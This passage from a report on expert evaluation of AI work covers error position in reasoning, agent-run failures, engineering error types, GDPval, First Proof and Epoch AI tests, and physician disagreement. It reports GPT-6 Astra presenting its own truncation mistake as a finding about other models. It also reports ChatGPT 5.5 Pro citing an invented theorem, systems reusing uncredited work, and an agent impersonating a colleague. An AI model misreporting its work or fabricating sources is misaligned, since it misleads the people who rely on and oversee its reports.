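| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning in writing | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% |

Step 4 was by far the hardest, even when the first three answers were guaranteed to be correct. When models that answered directly had to rely on their own earlier answers, their average error rate at step 4 rose by 4.7 points to 33.0%. Carried-over mistakes therefore explain only a small part of its difficulty.

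Gu and colleagues suggest that combining several facts is inherently hard, but the fourth question may just be harder than the others. They discarded generated questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly, and the answer to the last step is also the answer to the whole question. If the evaluation questions went through the same filter, the filter would have favoured chains with a hard last step. A better test would put the same small question at different positions in the chain.

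Some evidence suggests that the risk of error rises in very long tasks. In one analysis, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* counts errors on one rule and excludes every step after a run's first mistake. Up to step 200, models made 3 errors in 2,682 steps on one machine and 2 in 2,612 on another. After step 200, they made 5 in 385 and 5 in 414, so the error rate was more than ten times as high on both machines. But this comparison relies on only ten late errors, and the researchers chose this way of counting after seeing the data.

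*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that the difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of an error in a chain of reasoning. Early errors might do more damage because more of the answer depends on them, and overall they carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% for errors in the middle and 22.5% for late ones. But among errors with three or four steps still to come, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. A developer who is short of experts therefore has little reason to have them check only the opening steps.

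### Conversations and long texts

An error's position is harder to interpret in a conversation, because the user decides when to give each fact. In the three-turn version of the depreciation problem, the user mentions the sale at the second turn and the purchase date only at the third. Suppose the model assumes three full years of ownership at the second turn, which gives a tax of $4,000, and repeats that figure at the third turn instead of revising it to $1,500.

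One reviewer might place the error at the third turn, where the model ignored a new fact, and another at the second, where it made an assumption without telling the user. The error could not have appeared at the first turn, because nobody had mentioned a sale yet. Errors may therefore appear in late turns because that is when users reveal the difficult facts. A developer could test whether the conversation itself causes errors by putting all the facts into one prompt and having experts compare the answer with the one from the conversation.

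The denominator for error rates also changes during a conversation. Users who notice a mistake may correct it or leave, so the conversations that reach a tenth turn aren't a random sample of those that began. Reviewers who mark only long conversations will miss the errors that made users leave early.

In a long factual text, most statements don't depend on one another. An investment memo can contain a wrong founding date in its second paragraph and a sound risk analysis four pages later. Reviewers therefore learn little about the rest of the text from its first error, and more from the share of checkable statements in each part that are false. If experts find four false statements among 40 in the first half of a memo and four among 20 in the second, the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% even though the counts are equal.

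### Agent runs

Agent runs combine both problems, because some steps depend on earlier ones and others don't. *Who&When*, a public collection, contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. For each run, a person marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched 88 of these runs and seven from another collection for the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure. In 37 of the 88 runs, that fault came before the step that the person had marked as decisive. Both labels can be right. If an agent copies a wrong date at step 4 and at step 20 skips the check that would have caught it, correcting either step could save the run.

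The earlier labels, however, come from Anthropic's Claude, not from experts. Claude read each run and located the fault, and it rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases. Its labels were compared with the human labels afterwards. Where the two differ, there is no independent evidence that Claude was right.

By Claude's labels, half of the faults entered within the first 18% of the run. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. The 18% figure comes only from failed runs, so it can't establish that early steps are riskier. Calculating that risk would also require data on the early steps of successful runs.

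When an agent keeps going after a mistake, the mistake also falls earlier relative to the length of the run. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 of its 98 actions waiting for a reply. A mistake at the tenth action would fall about a tenth of the way through this run. If the agent had given up after waiting for three turns, the same mistake would have fallen halfway through a run of 20 actions.

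A developer may learn more from what happened after the fault than from where it occurred. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' records contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

The cause also affects whether a restart would help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An expert correcting such a run would have to change the plan as well as the step where it failed.

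Some failures come from outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in *Who&When*, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found these cases, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 21 of 25 such runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator. They may have correctly identified an earlier mistake, but a form with fields only for an agent and a step gave them no place to record the crash.

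### EngTrace

A developer can't tell what kind of error a model made from the error's position. A wrong fourth step might contain an arithmetic mistake or the wrong formula, and a calculator could prevent only the arithmetic mistake.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) studied whole answers and individual steps in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Its problems come from 150 templates, which are programs that choose realistic values and calculate the answer and every intermediate quantity. Reviewers can use these intermediate quantities, called milestones, to check how much of a derivation is right even if its final answer is wrong.

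In one part of the work, five models (Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered 60 problems. Fifteen engineers, three per branch, labelled the 300 answers without seeing which model wrote each one. They marked every step as correct, correct by an alternative method, incorrect or not a claim, and gave the type of error for each incorrect step. They also judged the milestones, the final answer and whether the reasoning was sound.

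The engineers then wrote a reason for each of their 1,042 "incorrect" labels. Three people labelled every answer, so several labels often referred to the same step. In further rounds, each engineer relabelled seven answers, and the engineers resolved their disagreements on 255 steps.

Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on milestones and 0.781 on steps. It fell as the judgements became more detailed, but 0.781 is still high for judging every line of a derivation. When engineers labelled the same answers twice, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.828.

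In answers with a correct final result, the engineers found 178 incorrect steps, and 175 of these were calculation slips. Wrong concepts behind right answers were therefore very rare in this sample. The figures may not apply to the whole collection, because the sample favoured problems with several-part or symbolic answers. Only three of its 15 templates asked for a single number, compared with 89 of the 150 in the full collection.

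### Kinds of error in wrong engineering answers

In a separate exercise, three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers by four other models. They checked each answer for six types of error in a fixed order and labelled it with the first one they found. The types were an invented value or equation, a wrong setup, a wrong formula, mixed-up units, a wrong sign and a miscalculation. The table gives the majority label.

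| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| Wrong formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Wrong setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Wrong sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Invented value or equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 137 |

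Calculation errors made up 64% of the total, even though the order of the questions made them less likely to be recorded. An answer that miscalculated in step 2 and used a wrong formula in step 6 would be labeled a formula error. The labels therefore describe the most fundamental error in each answer, which may not be the first.

The mix of errors changed with difficulty. Calculation errors accounted for 88% of the engineers' judgements on easy problems but 57% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas rose from 3% to 28%. Models seem to fail on easy problems mainly by making mistakes in carrying out the right method, and to use the wrong method more often on hard ones.

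In one problem, a calculation error hid a unit error. The problem's formula for the viscosity of a gas takes the molar mass in grams and the molecular diameter in ångströms, but Qwen3-235B converted these to kilograms and metres in its printed working. Dividing the resulting figures gives about 7 × 10¹³, an absurd viscosity, yet the model wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The right answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵. A program that rechecked the arithmetic flagged only the division. The conversions were the first mistake, so an engineer who followed the six questions would record a unit error.

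The table covers models at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B meant no extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 85% to 97% and Gemma 4 26B's from 87% to 94%, so it probably removed many of the calculation slips, but the engineers didn't read the new answers. Giving models the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini. This fits the table, where gpt-oss-20b has the most wrong formulas, although part of its gain came from leaving fewer answers unfinished.

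Some of the strongest models' remaining errors are in how they round the answer. The automatic check marked 126 final answers from the top five of the 11 models in the main evaluation as incorrect. Of these, 38 were within 0.2% of the target but didn't follow the question's rounding instructions. An engineer might still reject them, since an order quantity has to be a whole number, but they aren't evidence of a weakness in physics.

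Longer derivations failed more often. For gpt-oss-20b, 6% of answers scored zero when the solution had one milestone and 25% when it had six or more. If every milestone carried the same 6% risk, about 31% of six-milestone answers would fail, so length alone could explain the increase.

### Which kinds of error cost the answer

Common errors aren't necessarily harmful. Li and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B's long reasoning on their puzzles and planning problems. When the model derived something that its earlier results didn't permit, its odds of finishing with a wrong answer rather than a right one were 2.9 times as high as in attempts of the same length on the same task. Deriving a result it already had barely changed these odds. Abandoning an approach that could have worked also changed them little, but the model typically used about 21% of the text before returning to that approach.

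The largest effect was for attempts in which the model committed to an answer that contradicted the task or its own results. These attempts had ten times the odds of ending wrong, but the finding is nearly circular because an answer that contradicts the task is wrong by definition. A program assigned the labels, and annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions it flagged but only 32% of the abandoned approaches, so the figures for abandoned approaches are less reliable.

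Invented facts may be much more common in other work than in EngTrace, where there were three cases. EngTrace's problems supply most of the necessary values and don't require references, while a legal brief needs citations that a model could make up. Wang and colleagues studied agents that had to find information themselves, and most of the faults were fabrications or wrong decisions.

Studies also define error types differently, which makes it hard to compare how common each type is. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), experts and crowd workers marked the earliest errors in scientific and logical answers from 15 models. The paper uses "factual error" for a step that contradicts the question. If the question places John in New York and the model puts him in London, the model has misread its input, but a developer who saw only the label might think it lacked knowledge.

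### Misread images

Misreading is most visible in questions with pictures. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Like a count of first errors, this figure must be compared with how often the models could have made that kind of error. If 73% of the questions had tested visual perception, the models would have been no worse at them than at the rest. Selecting questions that models had already failed also affects the figure. Better evidence of a weakness is that additional reasoning helped far less with picture questions than with text questions.

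*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that act on a screen to solve puzzles in three-dimensional scenes. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of failures, faulty reasoning 35.5%, and clicking or dragging incorrectly 7.4%. Misjudging depth was the most common single mistake. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Misreading the screenshot accounted for 39 of Gemini 4 Argon's 56 additional failures.

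Perception errors also occurred in tasks meant to test other skills. Of 63 failures on puzzles that required the model to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object, 35 came from misreading the scene. These errors also came first in the solution, because the model had to read the picture before transforming the object. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would probably have blamed the model's reasoning.

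Even when models received a new image showing the result of each move, misreading still caused 48 of 63 failures. An agent can therefore misread the evidence it needs to correct itself.

Some apparent model errors are caused by flawed questions. In a pilot for *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, many apparent perception failures came from questions that were too vague. The researchers rewrote them until independent annotators interpreted them consistently. A reviewer who doesn't check whether a question is clear may record a perception failure when the model perceived the picture correctly but answered a different question from the one intended.

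## Grading complete pieces of work

An expert grading a forecast or a building plan has to decide whether it is fit for professional use, and finding errors is only part of that. Suppose a model builds a spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's profit, but types the results into the cells instead of writing formulas. The profit figure is right, so a program that compares it with an answer key will pass the work. But the shop's owner can't change the rent and see the effect on profit, which is the main reason to use a spreadsheet.

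Checking the final answer is even less useful for a proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that the statement is true and presented its argument as a complete proof. A grader who checked only that conclusion would have given it full marks, but all three referees rejected the proof because it used a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for all of them.

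Experts can use different standards to judge whether work is fit for use. In OpenAI's GDPval test, they choose between a model's work and a professional's. Referees for First Proof grade proofs roughly as they would for a journal. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, hold models to the standard the group expects of its employees.

### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks could be done on a computer. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the tasks. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

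Experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They had 14 years of experience on average, while Mercor reported an average of at least seven for its productivity index.

Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task made up of a request, any reference files and the finished product, or deliverable. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and some take weeks. At least three people reviewed each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation.

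Other experts in the same occupation graded the deliverables. Each grader received the request, its files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. The main result is the model's win rate against the professional's deliverable. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make these comparisons, but still recommends human experts.

The design is expensive. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task, 1,980 per model and 13,860 for the seven models in the study. A comparison took over an hour on average. If experts made each one separately, grading a single model would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, and cost about $200,000 at $100 an hour. The actual time and cost may be lower, because an expert who ranks several deliverables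 together has to read the request only once.

Repeated attempts and multiple graders show how much the model's work and the judgements vary. But all nine comparisons for a task use the same professional's deliverable, so a weak deliverable helps the model in all nine. The 95% margin of error around a win rate near 50% is somewhere between two and seven percentage points. It would be about two if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and nearly seven if the nine comparisons for each task always came out the same way, because only the 220 tasks would then count.

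### Agreement, style and the reasons work lost

Experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. To see what this could mean for a win rate, assume that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that there are no ties and that every expert has the same chance *q* of picking the better one. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

which gives a *q* of about 0.82. Under these assumptions, each expert picks the worse deliverable nearly one time in five.

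Such mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a model's work is really better in 30% of pairs, experts will prefer it in about 37%, because they wrongly favour it more often than they wrongly reject it. Collecting more separate votes makes the 37% more precise but no closer to 30%. Taking the majority vote of three experts on each pair would help more, since the majority would be right over 90% of the time if the experts erred independently.

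Claude Opus 4.1 did best: experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. The other models tested were GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. These scores are now out of date because newer models have overtaken the ones tested. The reasons experts gave for their choices are still useful because they show what a professional notices.

Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, though it was one of the two models with the fewest accuracy errors. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. These results come from automatically sorting the experts' explanations, with at most one label per deliverable. A report with a wrong total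 and an ugly layout therefore counts once, and its label doesn't show which flaw would have mattered more to a client.

Some of the formatting faults were easy to fix. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a general prompt instructing the model to check its work and view its files as images. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors also fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. Clients would welcome these changes, but they don't mean that the model had become better at accounting or engineering. Grading against a fixed answer key would have missed the improvement.

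The comparisons were also not fully blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts could have guessed where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts who recognized a model's work might have graded it lower because they worry about losing work to AI, or higher because they are impressed by AI. A future study could ask graders to guess which deliverable came from a model, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different verdicts.

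OpenAI is unlikely to have deliberately favoured its own models, because it ranked a competitor's model first. It did have an interest in the ranking, however, and it ran its own models with different tools from the ones available to Claude.

GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Each request supplies the full context, and the model can't ask questions. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. When the researchers supplied less context, the models did worse. A high win rate on fully specified tasks is therefore little evidence that a model can work out what a client wants, which can be the hardest part of a job.

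### First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment. A group of mathematicians posted ten research problems they had already solved, gave the public a week to try them with AI, and then published their solutions for the first time. Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify how much of the work a person had done. The organisers didn't grade the results, leaving correctness to be judged in an online discussion, where a long, confidently written proof might never get a careful reader.

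Abouzaid and colleagues changed both of these things in the second batch, which they completed in June 2026. They ran every system themselves, gave the systems no human help, and brought in 30 expert referees. They also published the prompts, logs, costs and referee reports.

Contributors to the second batch supplied problems, each with a proof of no more than eight pages that had never appeared on the internet. They agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. They also wrote down in advance how new and difficult each argument was, so they couldn't later call a problem easy just because a machine had solved it. Another mathematician checked each human proof.

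The contributors then tried the problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results, and none of the models solved any of the remaining ten. This is a mild form of adversarial selection, and it affects the results because three of the four systems in the final test used GPT-5.5 Pro, which is closely related to a model that had already failed.

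One of the four entries was an ordinary model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times to draft and check an answer. Each system had up to 24 hours to produce ten papers of at most 12 pages. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and the referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the papers.

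Every paper had two or three referees, who gave most weight to correctness. They could ask each other mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements. An editorial board then used their recommendations to give each paper one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that only matters of style remained. A paper needed "minor revisions" if it had a few errors that were easy to correct, and "major revisions" if carrying out its strategy would require significant further work. The board rejected papers unless it was clear that their strategy could be saved.

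Some referees found it hard to separate minor from major revisions, so the organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap and would not need to check the correction themselves. This is a useful way to define severity because it is based on how much expert work remains, not on how many mistakes there are.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
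|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | |

The organisers treat the top two grades as passes, so 17 of the 39 papers passed. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine papers because errors on OpenAI's side stopped it from answering one problem. Momus, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had technical faults, and its nine rejections probably understate its ability.

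The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and received a passing grade on the same number of problems. ProofCouncil received a higher grade than ChatGPT on two of the nine problems that both answered, and the same grade on the other seven. This is some evidence that a harness can improve on its underlying model, but two problems are weak support for a general claim.

### What the referees found

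The referees often saw papers that worked through routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one. On a tropical geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly and covered easy material at length, but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph. It wrongly claimed that standard arguments were enough and cited important works that had nothing to do with the claim. A reader who judged the paper by its general level of care would have been badly misled.

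A proof could depend entirely on a false citation. For a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Given the invented theorem, the rest of the proof was valid and trivial.

Referees also recognised good work that differed from the reference solution. ProofCouncil's proof about the random process was essentially flawless, took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger result. Another problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The contributors had proved it for all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the connection they had used but proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions. The referees believed this was new. Neither result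 contains the other. A grader looking for the contributors' answer would have failed the paper, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions.

The grades are more generous than their names suggest. A correct and comprehensible paper couldn't receive less than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Three systems solved a problem that Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own published work on Möbius bands, and all three relied heavily on his argument. Two never cited his paper, although they even reused his labels (T, B, D and H). The organisers say that a journal would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission, but all three papers passed. The grade therefore mostly measures whether the mathematics is right, and a reader who wants to know whether a journal would publish the paper also needs the referee's report.

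Blind refereeing didn't hide every referee's identity. One referee complained that related work was cited in a paper but "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The organisers note that readers can work out who wrote this comment, and the missing paper was Schwartz's. The author of a problem is especially well placed to judge attempts at it, but may also be harder on a system that has used their ideas without credit, although the grade wasn't lowered in this case.

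First Proof received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models it tests. It used some of the money for research funding for the referees, but none to pay the editorial board. Publishing the papers and reports lets other mathematicians check whether the verdicts were fair.

The grading took a lot of expert time. If 30 referees worked eight hours a day for two days, they spent about 480 hours on 39 papers, or four to six hours per report. The results show in detail how four systems, using models that were public on May 28, 2026, did on ten problems. They don't show how often those models would succeed on research questions in general, and newer models could do much better.

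### Epoch AI's workplace standard

Epoch AI's staff took their tasks from their own jobs. In an early version that Epoch AI published, the researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. An article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from data he supplied looked acceptable, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

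The group expanded this into a larger test in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a grading rubric based on what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each. The researchers warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have sent back or rejected every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

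While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output too tightly, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who trusted the report would draw a false conclusion rather than catch the mistake and repeat the runs with a higher limit. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it designed a graphic. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

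*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models the following month. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%.

Epoch's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would not have predicted this gap. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, a record at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In October, the index had put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1, yet the two got the same score on Epoch's tasks. An employer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either of the newer models, but the hand-graded results give a clear reason to try Fable 5.2 first for work like Epoch's.

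About eleven tasks from one employer can't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work generally. Another company might care less about research design and more about following a template. The standard also depends on the role. In the November study, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, but not as well as it expects of an employee.

A model can average 82% and still never pass, because even a high average leaves room for faults in every piece of work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 97% per criterion, it would meet them all a little more than half the time. Once the average is already high, a modest increase can therefore sharply raise the number of usable deliverables.

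Task selection also contributed to the failures. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. As with adversarial selection, the finding that no model passed any task applies only to the tasks that remained.

### What a win rate means, and what it leaves out

A win rate doesn't show whether either piece of work is good. A wrong tax calculation can beat a worse one, and a model's report that the client would have been happy to pay for can lose to an outstanding one. In First Proof, by contrast, the referees could reject every answer to a problem, and they did so for the metric geometry problem.

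The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The organisers present this as the quality that a paying client would accept. That is a reasonable approximation when the professional's work is only just acceptable, but many clients would accept something a little worse, especially if it were much cheaper.

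How ties are counted can change a win rate drastically. On the nine problems that both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered, ProofCouncil received a higher grade on two and the same grade on seven. Its win rate is 22% if ties count as losses, 61% if they count as half a win, and 100% if they count as wins or are left out.

GDPval's 47.6% counts ties as well as wins, so a model equal to the professional would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each wins or ties 55% of the time. At that tie rate, a model at 47.6% is 7.4 points below parity, rather than the 2.4 points it would be if parity were 50%.

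An even win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, and handling ties sensibly doesn't change that. Suppose two models each write 100 reports for companies considering an acquisition, and experts compare every report with one written by a professional. Minor faults cost $200 to fix. A serious error, such as leaving a debt out of the valuation, costs the client $500,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
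|---|---|---|
| Reports that win | 50 | 50 |
| Reports that lose because of minor faults | 50 | 46 |
| Reports that lose because of a serious error | 0 | 4 |
| Win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of the faults in the losing reports | $10,000 | $2,009,200 |

A developer who saw only the win rates would consider the models equal, but a client who knew about the four reports would not choose model B. GDPval's graders explained their choices in writing, so their explanations may already contain the information needed to tell such models apart. Graders could also mark each deliverable as usable, repairable or dangerous before comparing it with another. This would take little extra time after an hour of reading, and would produce something close to a referee's grade alongside the win rate.

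Finding rare errors also requires large samples. If one deliverable in 100 contains a serious error, the 660 that each model produced for GDPval would include about seven. A test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Epoch's staff can describe a model's typical faults in detail, but they could easily never see a disastrous mistake that it makes once in every hundred attempts.

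The choice of standard also affects estimates of how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model, reviews the output and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. With an average task of seven hours and a review of one hour, and with *p* as the chance that the expert accepts the output, the expected time is

1 + 7(1 − *p*) hours

so trying the model once saves time whenever *p* is above one in seven. Putting Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% into the formula gives 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. But that figure is a win rate, and *p* should be the share of deliverables that the expert would actually use. On Epoch's tasks that share was zero. If staff had to start again each time, the model would have turned a seven-hour job into an eight-hour one. If they could repair a nearly finished report in two hours, it would have saved them four. Neither the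 win rate nor the rubric score includes the repair time, which a grader would have to measure by fixing the work.

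## How often experts disagree, and why

GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and disagreement is common in other studies of expert review too. For example, two physicians might disagree about whether a chatbot's reply "gives appropriate follow-up advice" when it tells someone with a sore knee to rest it and see a doctor if the pain continues.

The second physician may simply be stricter and fail more replies on every subject. The criterion may also be vague about whether the reply has to give a number of days. Or competent physicians may disagree about the case itself because the user hasn't mentioned an age. A physician who pictures a 25-year-old runner accepts the advice, while one who pictures an 80-year-old after a fall wants an X-ray.

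A researcher can rarely tell from one disputed verdict whether the cause was a strict physician, a vague criterion or a difficult case, but can look for patterns across thousands of verdicts. A strict physician fails more answers on every criterion, a vague criterion causes disputes no matter who applies it, and a difficult case divides physicians who usually agree.

### Physician judgements in HealthBench

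In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for these patterns in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The cases come from HealthBench, a medical test separate from HealthBench Professional. Each case pairs one model answer with one of 34 criteria, which the physicians marked as met or not met. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements were one vote against one.

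The two researchers divided the variance of the verdicts, a measure of how much the verdicts differ, into three parts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8% and everything else for 81.8%.

The physician's share measures general strictness. Though small, it corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly seven percentage points in how often physicians pass an answer. A fairly strict physician would pass about 69% of cases and a fairly lenient one about 82%. If the strict one marked all of model A's answers and the lenient one all of model B's, B could appear 13 points better even if the models were equally good. But strictness explains little of the disagreement in HealthBench as a whole. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the dispute rate changed by only 0.06 points.

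The criterion's 15.8% share of the variance mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. Physicians can agree completely about that, so the figure doesn't measure vagueness. To study vagueness, the researchers ran a second analysis of whether each case was disputed, and there the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Even a 3.9% share means that dispute rates for different criteria typically vary by about eight points around the 23% average, so rates of 15% and 31% would both be ordinary. Criteria that called for a value judgement were disputed somewhat more often, but three AI models decided which criteria those were, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

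### What the other 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case and interpret it as disagreement. They say it combines physicians' differing reactions to particular cases with each physician's own inconsistency from one day to the next.

Their model of the verdicts has no term for the case, though. If the physicians had agreed on every case, passing 77% and failing 23%, the model would still assign most of the variance to the remainder, because good and bad answers to the same criterion would receive different verdicts. The 81.8% therefore includes real differences in quality that physicians agree about.

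The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If two physicians each passed 77% of cases without looking at the answers, they would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of them. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which is 64% of that figure. About 64% of the variance therefore lies between physicians judging the same case, and the other 36% between cases. Subtracting strictness from the first figure and the criterion from the second gives this split:

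| Source of variance | Published share | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion easier or harder to meet | 15.8% | 16% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agree about | Included in the 81.8% | 21% |
| Disagreement about the particular case | Included in the 81.8% | 61% |

The main conclusion still holds, because disagreement about particular cases remains by far the largest part. But about a quarter of what the researchers interpret as disagreement is probably the physicians correctly telling good answers from bad ones.

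Some of the 61% may also reflect physicians' inconsistency with themselves rather than disagreement with each other. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. The simplest way to measure this for model answers would be to include some of each physician's earlier cases in their later batches.

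### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already agreed on what kind of uncertainty the user's request involved. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which the user could clear up, and irreducible if the medicine itself was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the request | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
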